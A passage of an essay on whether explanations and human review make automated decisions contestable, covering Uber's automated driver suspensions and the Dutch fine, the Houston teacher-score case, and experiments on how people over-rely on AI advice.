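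The press release reports no comparison between right and wrong rulings and no test of whether participants understood the explanations. But one result suggests that much of the effect was reassurance. The process explanation, a general account of how the AI system works, lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points. The outcome explanation, which described how the system had reached its recommendation, lowered it by 0.93. The process explanation had most of the effect of the outcome explanation, even though it tells a person little about whether the system got her own case right.

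The researchers' own analysis supports this. Explanations built trust mainly by making people feel that the process was fair, and a sense of being treated with respect accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. A company could give people that feeling with a courteous letter that contained nothing they could check. These percentages are uncertain, though, because the researchers decided at random who received an explanation, but not who felt respected. People who already trusted the court more may also have reported more respect.

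It would be unfair to call all of this acquiescence. A person given no reasons may want to appeal just to learn them, and may sensibly lose interest once she has. Someone who thought the AI ruled more or less at random would be right to trust it more after learning that it didn't. Respect also matters for its own sake, and a court that politely explains its rulings to the losing side is better than one that doesn't, even if no ruling changes.

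Earlier experiments found similar effects on perceived fairness. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge, and that the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret. But CK needed to be able to notice when a process had gone wrong, which is different from thinking it fair.

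The difference matters most when the organization that made the decision also writes the explanation. If a phone company tried several versions of Eva's letter and kept the one that led to the fewest complaints, it could end up with the one she learned least from. This could happen without the company lying to her, if it chose the counterfactual about income over the list that included her wrong address.

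The Dublin participants had nothing at stake, and people who have lost a real case might read an explanation much more critically. There is little evidence on how they respond. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the British justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had been triaged, advised on or decided with the help of AI. A court could start to test this by giving different explanations to comparable litigants and recording how many appealed and how many appeals succeeded. If explanations help people judge decisions, fewer people should appeal and a larger share of appeals should succeed.

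## Uber drivers suspended by software and the role of human review

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million because it found that, between 2018 and 2022, the company's software had blocked drivers' accounts without anyone reviewing their cases. The software tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them. It blocked an account if the ratings fell too low or the data pointed to fraud.

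Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Both depend on the driver's intentions, which the data can't show directly. A driver who detours around a closed road leaves much the same record as one who wants a higher fare.

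CK, the customer who couldn't get a phone contract, needed an explanation so that she could dispute the refusal. A blocked driver needs one too, but he also needs someone at Uber who can consider his answer and restore his account. Human review is meant to provide a person who examines the automated output and has the information and authority to overrule it.

### What four drivers won in Amsterdam

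Before the fine, four drivers had taken Uber to court in Amsterdam after it accused them of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* says that three worked in Britain and one in Portugal. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, only one driver's message described what he was supposed to have done, so the other three had no specific allegation to answer.

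The drivers asked for the logic behind the decisions. The GDPR entitles people to this when a decision is fully automated. Uber answered that people had made the decisions. It said that its software only detected possible fraud, and that the company closed an account only if two employees on its risk team agreed. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the district court accepted this and held that the decisions weren't automated.

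The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber said that its risk team in Krakow had investigated each case by hand, but the court found no proof that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation from WageIndicator's *April 2023*). The court had no examples or figures showing that the team contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block.

The court accepted that a person had been involved in one driver's case, because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. As BDK Advokati explains, Uber had not given the other three drivers a chance to present their side. An interview can bring out facts that the software didn't have, though it doesn't guarantee a fair decision. Two employees who look only at the software's output can't add much, even if they agree.

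According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, the court also ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their general weighting, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why they had lost their work. Uber had argued that this would reveal trade secrets about its fraud detection. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) says the court rejected that as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Later that year, the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, and the penalties reached €584,000.

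The argument that explanations help drivers evade fraud detection has some force. A driver who knows that Uber investigates detours longer than 3 kilometers can keep his detours to 2.9. But Uber can tell a driver which trips it considers fraudulent without disclosing the threshold, and to answer the accusation, he usually needs to know the trips more than the threshold.

### The €825 million fine

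The regulator's case began in France. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority CNIL, says that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

According to the authority's statement, which Paganini (2026) quotes at length in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber temporarily blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed them if the ratings stayed low. "There was no human assessment here," the authority said. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and said that Uber had since stopped both violations.

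The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the GDPR doesn't forbid companies from scoring drivers or closing their accounts. The regulation's restriction on fully automated decisions applied here because losing an income is clearly a serious effect.

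Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and says its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. It told Reuters that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a person reviewed these cases before it permanently closed any account. It also denies that it ever automated permanent closures, which contradicts the regulator's finding on low ratings.

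Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it closed only 126 accounts in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number is small for a company of Uber's size, but it covers only one year and one reason for closure, and it excludes drivers whose accounts were temporarily blocked. The regulator has not published its own count.

The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 percent. Uber has appealed, so neither the findings nor the amount is final. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that almost 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge.

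Part of the appeal may depend on whether anyone opened a driver's file before Uber closed his account. Uber's records should show this, but they will be less helpful for determining whether the person who opened the file did anything useful with it, which was the problem in the Amsterdam case.

### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch authority published guidance on this in July 2025, a year before the fine. The press release for the guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives loan applications and online job applications as examples of where people have a right to human intervention.

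Suppose Uber's software flags a driver called Daniel for taking detours, and an employee called Anna has to decide whether to close his account.

#### Evidence about Daniel

Anna needs the route of each suspicious trip, any roadworks along it, the passenger's messages and Daniel's account. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated* (2025), the authority's guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. If Anna sees only the data the software processed, she will probably reach the same result as the software, but more slowly.

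Daniel may be the only person who knows that a passenger asked him to stop at a pharmacy. But he won't know to mention the stop unless Uber tells him which trip it is asking about, so Anna's review depends on Daniel getting an explanation as well.

#### The reason for the flag

Anna can't tell from a fraud score of 0.87 what to check. If she learns that the software flagged Daniel's account because of three long trips on May 12, she can look up those trips, which makes the flag much easier to verify. But the explanation has to be faithful. If the software actually flagged Daniel for his cancellations, Anna could clear him of the detours without ever examining what caused the flag.

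Organizations that responded to the Dutch authority's consultation said that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can understand an algorithm's data and processes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. That claim is too strong for Daniel's case, since Anna could investigate his trips without understanding the software. It is more convincing when a score is the only evidence.

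#### The system's error rates

Suppose Uber has 10,000 drivers, of whom 100 are committing fraud. The software flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,900 honest drivers, or 198 people. Of the 288 drivers flagged, only 90 are guilty, or 31 percent. A flagged driver like Daniel is therefore more likely to be honest than guilty, but Anna may assume he is almost certainly guilty if she knows only that the software catches nine in ten fraudsters and rarely flags an honest driver.

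Uber can't work out the software's error rates by counting the flags that reviewers overturn, because that count leaves out every mistake the reviewers missed. It would have to thoroughly investigate random samples of both flagged and unflagged drivers.

#### Time and authority

At 20 minutes each, the 288 cases would take Anna 96 hours. At two minutes each, she would finish in under 10 hours, but she would barely have time to read the passengers' messages, let alone talk to the drivers. The quality of a company's review depends largely on how many cases it expects a reviewer to finish in a day.

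The Dutch authority said in draft guidance that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when necessary. Uber's risk team formally had this power, since both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. But each might also have relied on the other to do the checking. A reviewer's incentives matter too. Her manager can see the mistake in the company's accounts if she clears a driver who turns out to be a fraudster, but the company may never find out if she closes an honest driver's account.

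#### Where review helps less

Low ratings are harder to review than suspected fraud. A driver's average may be calculated correctly and still be unfair, for example because passengers marked him down for his accent. Anna can read comments and check whether the average is based on 15 trips or 1,500, but she can't find out why a passenger gave two stars. Her review could catch a few clear cases. Beyond those, it is up to Uber's managers and regulators to decide whether the company should dismiss drivers over ratings at all.

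WIE International, a foundation, has brought a collective claim in the Netherlands over Uber's automated pay and ride allocation. In the court document *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it argues that these decisions are also made without human intervention. Uber's software sets fares too quickly for anyone to review each one before a driver accepts the ride, so a person could at most review the rules or a sample of the results.

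### What British and Californian law ask of the reviewer

Verdier wanted a person to look at each case before the driver lost his income. A law can instead let software decide and give the affected person a right to human review afterwards.

Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can now use its legitimate interest as the legal basis for fully automated decisions, which EU law does not allow. The company must tell people about these decisions and give them a way to contest them and get a human review. The law firm adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain.

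Under the Act, a decision counts as fully automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, though a company has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

California's privacy regulator has more specific rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in important decisions about matters such as loans, housing and work. Those decisions include suspending independent contractors, so the rules could apply to a driver like Daniel. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the person meets three conditions, which are included in the table.

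| | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main rights of the affected person | To be told about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it | To opt out of the technology, with exceptions, and to learn how it was used in the decision |
| Role of review after the decision | The company must provide it on request | A business that offers a proper human appeal need not offer an opt-out |
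| What a person must do for the decision not to count as automated | Be meaningfully involved | Know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
| Time per case and error rates | Not specified | Not specified |

California's test would probably exclude an employee who approves flags without opening the files. But a company could train its reviewers and give them full access and authority, yet expect them to settle a case in two minutes. A regulator would then have to show that the reviewers weren't really analyzing the information.

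Reviewing only disputed decisions leaves more time for each one, and the reviewer hears from the affected person. But it doesn't help people who don't ask for a review. In a survey by the Dutch authority, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Others may be too discouraged to ask, or may be reassured by an explanation they can't check, as may have happened in the Dublin experiment on appeals. A driver who wins a review after three weeks has still lost three weeks' income, unless the company compensates him.

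If a fraudster could do a lot of damage in an hour, there is a reasonable case for blocking the account briefly and reviewing it promptly. That is a weak argument for suspending drivers over low ratings before a review, because ratings build up over many trips and leave plenty of time for a person to review the case first.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the GDPR's provision on automated decisions to say that a company may decide by automated means even if a person could have made the decision. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text.

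### The Houston teachers' secret scores

In Houston, Texas, the public school officials who decided which teachers to keep couldn't check the scores they used. The district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to students' progress on tests. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS.

SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and did not show them to the teachers or the district. The district admitted it didn't verify the scores. Even a principal or hearing officer who listened to a teacher with an open mind and unlimited time could be unable to say whether her score was right.

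The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith considered whether the system gave teachers due process. The US Constitution forbids public bodies from taking someone's property without a fair procedure, and a teacher's contract can give her a property interest in her job. Before the district ends that job, it has to tell her the reasons in enough detail for her to show any errors in them.

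The district had given teachers general information about how the scores worked. Smith thought this was not enough, because a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and a teacher had no way to find out. He compared the case with one from 1982, in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over laboratory drug tests. The controllers knew what they were accused of and why, but they couldn't challenge the evidence because the laboratory had destroyed the samples, which meant they couldn't be tested again.

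Mistakes were also difficult to correct. EVAAS calculated teachers' scores in relation to one another, so changing one score could alter others. When a teacher asked about an error, the district told her it could not simply recalculate her score.

#### How due process differs from a right to an explanation

A teacher who asks for an explanation wants to know how SAS arrived at her score. The due-process claim was that the district must not dismiss her based on a score that nobody outside SAS could verify. A clear summary of the main factors might give her the explanation she asked for, but she still couldn't tell whether SAS had calculated the score correctly, so the due-process claim would remain. CK has the same problem even with a right to an explanation.

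The remedy is also different. Smith wrote that if a public agency relies on secret algorithms in a way incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone, and he did not order SAS to reveal its formula. The district could keep the software or use the scores to dismiss people, but perhaps not both.

The reasoning binds only public bodies, so it would not have helped an American driver against Uber, and it protects only people who have a property interest in what they stand to lose. It also covers only procedure. Smith rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too irrational for the district to use at all. His ruling allowed the procedural claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled first, later in 2017. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

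### Whether reviewers check

Anna may have everything she needs and still approve the flags without much thought. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) tested how the quality of an AI system affects this in a working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 résumés for the applicants' mathematical ability, and he could check their assessments against test scores.

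In one experiment, a researcher randomly chose which recruiters got recommendations from an AI system and how accurate those recommendations were. Recruiters with the more accurate AI made less accurate assessments than those with the less accurate one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation. Recruiters with the less accurate AI learned to work with it and improved over time. Most of the effect came from experienced recruiters.

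Better advice can lead to worse results if the person receiving it checks it less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI judges 90 of 100 applicants correctly and a recruiter accepts everything it recommends. She is right 90 times. Another AI judges only 80 correctly, so she examines each résumé. She corrects 15 of the 20 errors and wrongly overrules 4 of the 80 right answers, so she is right 76 + 15 = 91 times.

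Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI together may sometimes get the best results when the AI is less accurate. More accurate software could still be better for Uber's drivers, even if reviewers stopped paying attention. In the example with 10,000 drivers, the software wrongly flagged 198 people. If alert reviewers cleared 150 of them, Uber would still suspend 48 honest drivers. If better software wrongly flagged only 5 and inattentive reviewers cleared none, Uber would suspend just those 5.

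A company can't assume a reviewer will catch the few errors a good system makes. The reviewer is least prepared for those errors because the system is right nearly every other time. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be made aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, but awareness alone may not keep a reviewer attentive through a long queue of correct flags.

The experiment is limited evidence about Uber. Dell'Acqua's recruiters judged one measurable skill for a researcher, whereas a fraud team works for a company that wants fraud stopped and rarely learns whether its decisions were right. He also varied the AI's accuracy, not whether it gave reasons. Other experiments have tested whether explanations make people check more carefully, using tasks such as estimating apartment prices and solving mazes.

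### Someone to blame or someone who can correct

If Uber had paid someone to approve each flag in ten seconds, that would not have helped the drivers and might well have left them worse off. Until the appeal, the four drivers in the Amsterdam case had no proper review, and they got no explanation because their cases had supposedly been reviewed.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Anna would be in this position if Uber gave her two minutes for each case and then disciplined her for closing Daniel's account.

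The people affected by a decision need someone to answer for it, and in Bovens's sense of accountability that should usually be the company. Uber chose the software, set the thresholds and decided how many reviewers to hire. Anna can be responsible for carelessness in Daniel's case without being responsible for a process that made careful work impossible.

A company has to test its reviewers to find out whether they can correct mistakes. Counting the flags they overturn isn't enough, because they may overturn right flags as readily as wrong ones. Suppose they overturn 12 of the 288 flags, but 4 of those 12 drivers are guilty and 8 are honest. The reviewers have then upheld 86 of the 90 right flags and 190 of the 198 wrong ones, about 96 percent in both cases. Their discernment is practically zero, and choosing 12 flags at random would give about the same result.

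A better test is to mix cases that investigators have already settled into the normal queue, without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers clear most of the honest drivers and few of the fraudsters, the review is working. A regulator could ask for these results instead of a description of the procedure. In 2021, Uber convinced a court by describing a procedure in which two employees had to agree.

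## Apartment prices, hotel reviews and mazes in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on explanations are much like testing reviewers on cases that have already been settled. The researchers know the right answers and make sure that some of the AI's advice is wrong. They show explanations to only some participants, then compare how well the two groups do.

### An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms

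In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate what apartments in one New York neighborhood had sold for, with help from a simple model. The model started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another version used six more facts, such as the distance to the subway.

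Some participants saw the numbers inside the model and could follow the sum. Others saw only the estimate, and one group had no model. The two versions of the model gave the same rounded estimates for all but one of the test apartments, so the groups with a model differed almost only in how much of it they could see.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what price the model would estimate, saw its estimate and then gave their own. People who could see inside the two-fact model were the best at guessing its estimates, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, because participants' own estimates were on average worse than the model's.

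The last apartment, which the researchers had invented to exploit a weakness in the model, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure had the information they needed to spot the mistake, but they stayed closer to the inflated estimate than those who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

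Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. People who were busy with the model's numbers may not have noticed the odd layout. They may also have been influenced by the model's high estimate, which they had just worked out for themselves and could still see when they gave their own. People who saw a black box tended to guess too low when predicting the model's estimate, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the layout.

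A later experiment with 800 people left out the guessing step, which removed the misleading figure from the screen. People who could see inside the model still did worse, so information overload seems the more likely cause. Some participants also saw a red warning, which didn't explain the model but pointed out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and for people who saw it, seeing inside the model made no significant difference.

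The experiments also give a good reason to use interpretable models. The researchers could design the trick apartment because they had seen from the model's numbers how much weight it put on bathrooms. The developers of the pneumonia model found its asthma fault the same way.

### Whether a team can beat its best member

Many earlier studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues compared these results with how well the AI did alone.

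| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% correct | 74.6% correct |
| Guessing a person's income category | 65% correct | 75% correct | 73% correct |
| Estimating apartment prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

People could hardly tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They did much better with the AI's help, but would have done better still by accepting all its advice. An explanation that merely made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores.

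Schemmer and colleagues later used fake hotel reviews to test whether explanations do more than that, comparing people's answers before and after they saw the advice. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), explanations of which features mattered most led people to adopt more of the correct advice without also adopting more of the wrong advice. This is one of the more favorable results for explanations.

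Bansal and colleagues wanted a setting in which a person and an AI together had a real chance of doing better than either alone. They ran studies with 1,626 crowd workers on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, getting 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the law questions right. In the review tasks, they also paid a bonus for getting more than 90 percent right, which nobody could earn by simply following the AI.

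One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and some groups also saw the words against it. For the law questions, the explanation was a short written argument adapted from a test preparation book.

On beer reviews, people alone got 82 percent right and the AI alone 84 percent. Together they got 89 percent with only the confidence figure and 88 percent with highlighted words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On all three tasks, the teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no kind of explanation did significantly better than the confidence figure alone.

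The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help and so learned to rely on it less.

Highlights chosen by a person didn't significantly improve decisions about the reviews either, so poor software was not the only problem. Yet on beer reviews, 70 percent of participants who saw these highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence figure. A company that judged its explanations by a satisfaction survey would have thought they worked.

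### What checking costs

Following an argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering the question. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think this is why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they would gain from a correct answer. If the explanation doesn't save them any effort, they might as well accept the advice or do the task themselves.

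Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who worked on the study with Bansal, similarly argue that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes because they could make a maze harder without changing anything else. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was right. A simulated AI named an exit and was correct 80 percent of the time. In some groups, it also showed its path from the start to that exit. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

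#### A maze worth 50 cents

Suppose Maria gets 50 cents for each correct answer and values her time at 20 cents a minute, the rate the study paid most participants. She knows from practice that the AI is right four times in five. She can accept its answer, solve the maze herself, or check the AI's path and solve the maze only if the path is wrong.

The times in this example are invented. A person solves an easy maze in 6 seconds and a hard one in 60. She needs 3 seconds to check a highlighted path in the easy maze and 12 seconds in the hard one. If the path comes as a list of words ("left, up, right"), she needs 45 seconds to trace it through the hard maze. If the path turns blue after crossing a wall, she needs only 3 seconds to check it.

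The table shows her expected earnings minus the value of her time. For example, checking the highlighted path in the hard maze costs 4 cents of her time. One time in five she must then solve the maze, which takes another 20 cents' worth, or 4 cents on average, leaving 50 − 4 − 4 = 42 cents.

| | Accept the answer | Solve the maze | Check the path first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 40 cents | 48 cents | 48.6 cents |
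| Hard maze, no path | 40 cents | 30 cents | Not possible |
| Hard maze, path in words | 40 cents | 30 cents | 31 cents |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 40 cents | 30 cents | 42 cents |
| Hard maze, path turns blue | 40 cents | 30 cents | 45 cents |

In the easy maze, Maria catches the AI's mistakes with or without the path, because solving the maze takes so little effort. In the hard maze, she accepts whatever the AI advises unless the path is quick to check. The written path contains the same information as the highlighted one, but it doesn't help her because it takes too long to follow.

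In general, checking is better than accepting the answer if

*c* < (1 − *p*) × (*b* − *s*)

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* the share of answers that are right, *b* the value of a correct answer to the person, and *s* the cost of solving the task after finding a mistake. For the hard maze, this gives 0.2 × (50 − 20) = 6 cents, or 18 seconds. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, Maria could spend only 4.5 seconds, so she would stop checking the ordinary highlighted path. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who paid less attention when their AI was more accurate, behaved as this calculation would suggest.

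#### What happened in the mazes

The results mostly matched the account. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit, and more of their final answers were right. People who were given the path in words accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted, and did no better than people who were given no path.

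In an exploratory study, none of the 15 people who saw the path turn blue accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people seldom accept an answer they can plainly see is wrong. In another study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

The account also makes sense of the earlier experiments. A reader needed only about 17 seconds for a beer or book review, so highlighting words could save little time. In the apartment task, people could use the numbers inside the model to check its arithmetic, which nobody doubted. To judge whether the price was right, they had to know what a buyer would pay for a third bathroom, and the model's numbers didn't help with that.

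Mazes are an unusually favorable case for explanations, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Most explanations of predictions don't provide such proof. For example, someone can quickly read the highlighted words in a hotel review, but those words don't establish that the review is fake.

### Explanations that persuade

The account predicts that an explanation will make no difference if it doesn't make checking easier. It does not explain why explanations led people to accept more wrong answers with the beer reviews and law questions, or why people who could see inside the apartment model did worse than those who couldn't. A smaller failure occurred in the maze study itself, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to help in mazes of 25 by 25 squares but found no clear effect.

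Perhaps people take the presence of reasons as a sign that the answer is good. Two experiments from 2026 looked at this with language models, which can write fluent reasons for any prediction.

#### Written reasons with more or less salesmanship

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether a person's income was above a certain level or whether a student would pass a course, based on facts about that person or student. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a prediction. One group saw only the prediction, and three others also saw reasons for it, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

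The reasons did not significantly change how many decisions were right, but people followed the AI more often when they saw neutral reasons than when they saw none. Extremely persuasive reasons had less of this effect, possibly because people found them unconvincing. A plain paragraph may therefore increase reliance on a prediction more than one that oversells it.

Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling the two apart. People who also saw reasons accepted more predictions of both kinds, and much of the increase came from wrong ones, so they appear to have been less discerning. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the finding on accuracy.

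#### Advice split between photographs and specifications

A used-car buyer can look at photographs and technical data, and an AI system can assess each separately before giving overall advice. The buyer might take a conflict between the two assessments as a warning. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices in German car advertisements were reasonable. The overall advice was right for 75 percent of the cars.

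The acceptance rates below follow from the published results, and discernment is the difference between them.

| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Discernment | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| With written reasons | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
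| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions rises from one row to the next, and the improvement from written reasons was statistically significant. But discernment hardly changes, so people mainly became more willing to accept the advice. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made 75 percent of their decisions correct.

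When the separate assessments agreed with each other, people accepted the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Conflicting assessments did not serve as a warning, because people who saw them decided much as they would have without them.

The participants had some reason to trust agreement, since outside the laboratory two assessments based on different evidence are often more likely to be right if they agree. Mishra and colleagues deliberately chose the cars so that agreement did not make the assessments more likely to be right, because they wanted to find out how people react to agreement itself. The experiment therefore can't show how useful separate assessments would be in a system where agreement is a sign of accuracy.

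### When more is at stake

Maria would check more carefully if a correct maze were worth $5. But *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people who are careless in a low-stakes experiment will take proper care over decisions that matter.

Participants looked at simulated X-rays of imaginary creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images again with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them. One group heard that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50. The other heard that it was life-threatening and expected £4.50, but would start to lose the money if fewer than 90 percent of their diagnoses were right. (Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.)

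With the AI's help, the group with more at stake spent longer on each diagnosis, but its diagnoses were no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong ones. In the group with less at stake, people who thought longer were more likely to stick to a correct judgment of their own, but this tendency largely disappeared in the group with more at stake.

This conflicts with the maze study, where people accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. The results may differ because extra effort is more useful in a maze. Anyone who traces a path for long enough will find out whether it works, but looking longer at a block creature may not help someone decide whether its posture counts as a symptom. Johnson suggests that when extra effort doesn't help, people under pressure may defer to the AI, partly because it lets them share the responsibility.

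The account based on the effort of checking is consistent with the first part of this, since greater rewards don't help people who have no way to check. It doesn't explain why people relied on the AI more. The AI in this experiment gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether an explanation would have helped the worried group or given them something else to rely on.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because only 52 people remained in the analysis and the difference in overreliance was modest. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so the threat of a deadly disease may not have made one group feel that more was at stake.

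### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another approach is to keep the explanation the same but make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with three designs of this kind, which they called cognitive forcing. In one, people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's advice, and in another they had to wait for the advice.

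These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people also accepted less of the AI's correct advice, and that they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that lets its staff choose their own software may therefore not get the most useful design.

One of the apartment experiments included a similar test, in which about 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. When they later saw its estimates, those who could see inside the model corrected its mistakes about as well as those who couldn't. They had probably noticed the three bathrooms before there were any other numbers to distract them.

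This is why asking for a first opinion may work better than a delay. A person who has already looked at the case knows something that the advice can contradict. But first opinions can be wrong, and people get attached to them.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The advice raised the share of correct predictions from 65.5 to 72.3 percent. When it contradicted people's first answer, they switched 48 percent of the time if the AI was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. The longer someone had spent on the first answer, the less likely they were to change it.

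The experiment also gives an idea of how closely people read explanations. In one explanation shown to some participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Only 13 percent of these participants followed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

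That is a sensible way to save effort, but if the person and the AI make the same mistake, the person won't read the explanation that might have exposed it.

Reading for longer didn't necessarily help either. People spent about four times as long on their second decision with a full-text explanation as with none. Among those with no experience of AI, the text persuaded 77 percent to switch when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. These figures come from an analysis the researchers designed after seeing the data, and they cover only a small part of the sample.

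### What the meta-analyses compared

A single experiment can mislead, so researchers have pooled the results of many. People often cite two meta-analyses together as evidence that explanations don't work, although the two address different questions.

Schemmer and colleagues (2022) compared people who saw only an AI's predictions with people who also saw explanations. They found that AI assistance improved people's decisions, but explanations did not improve them further on average.

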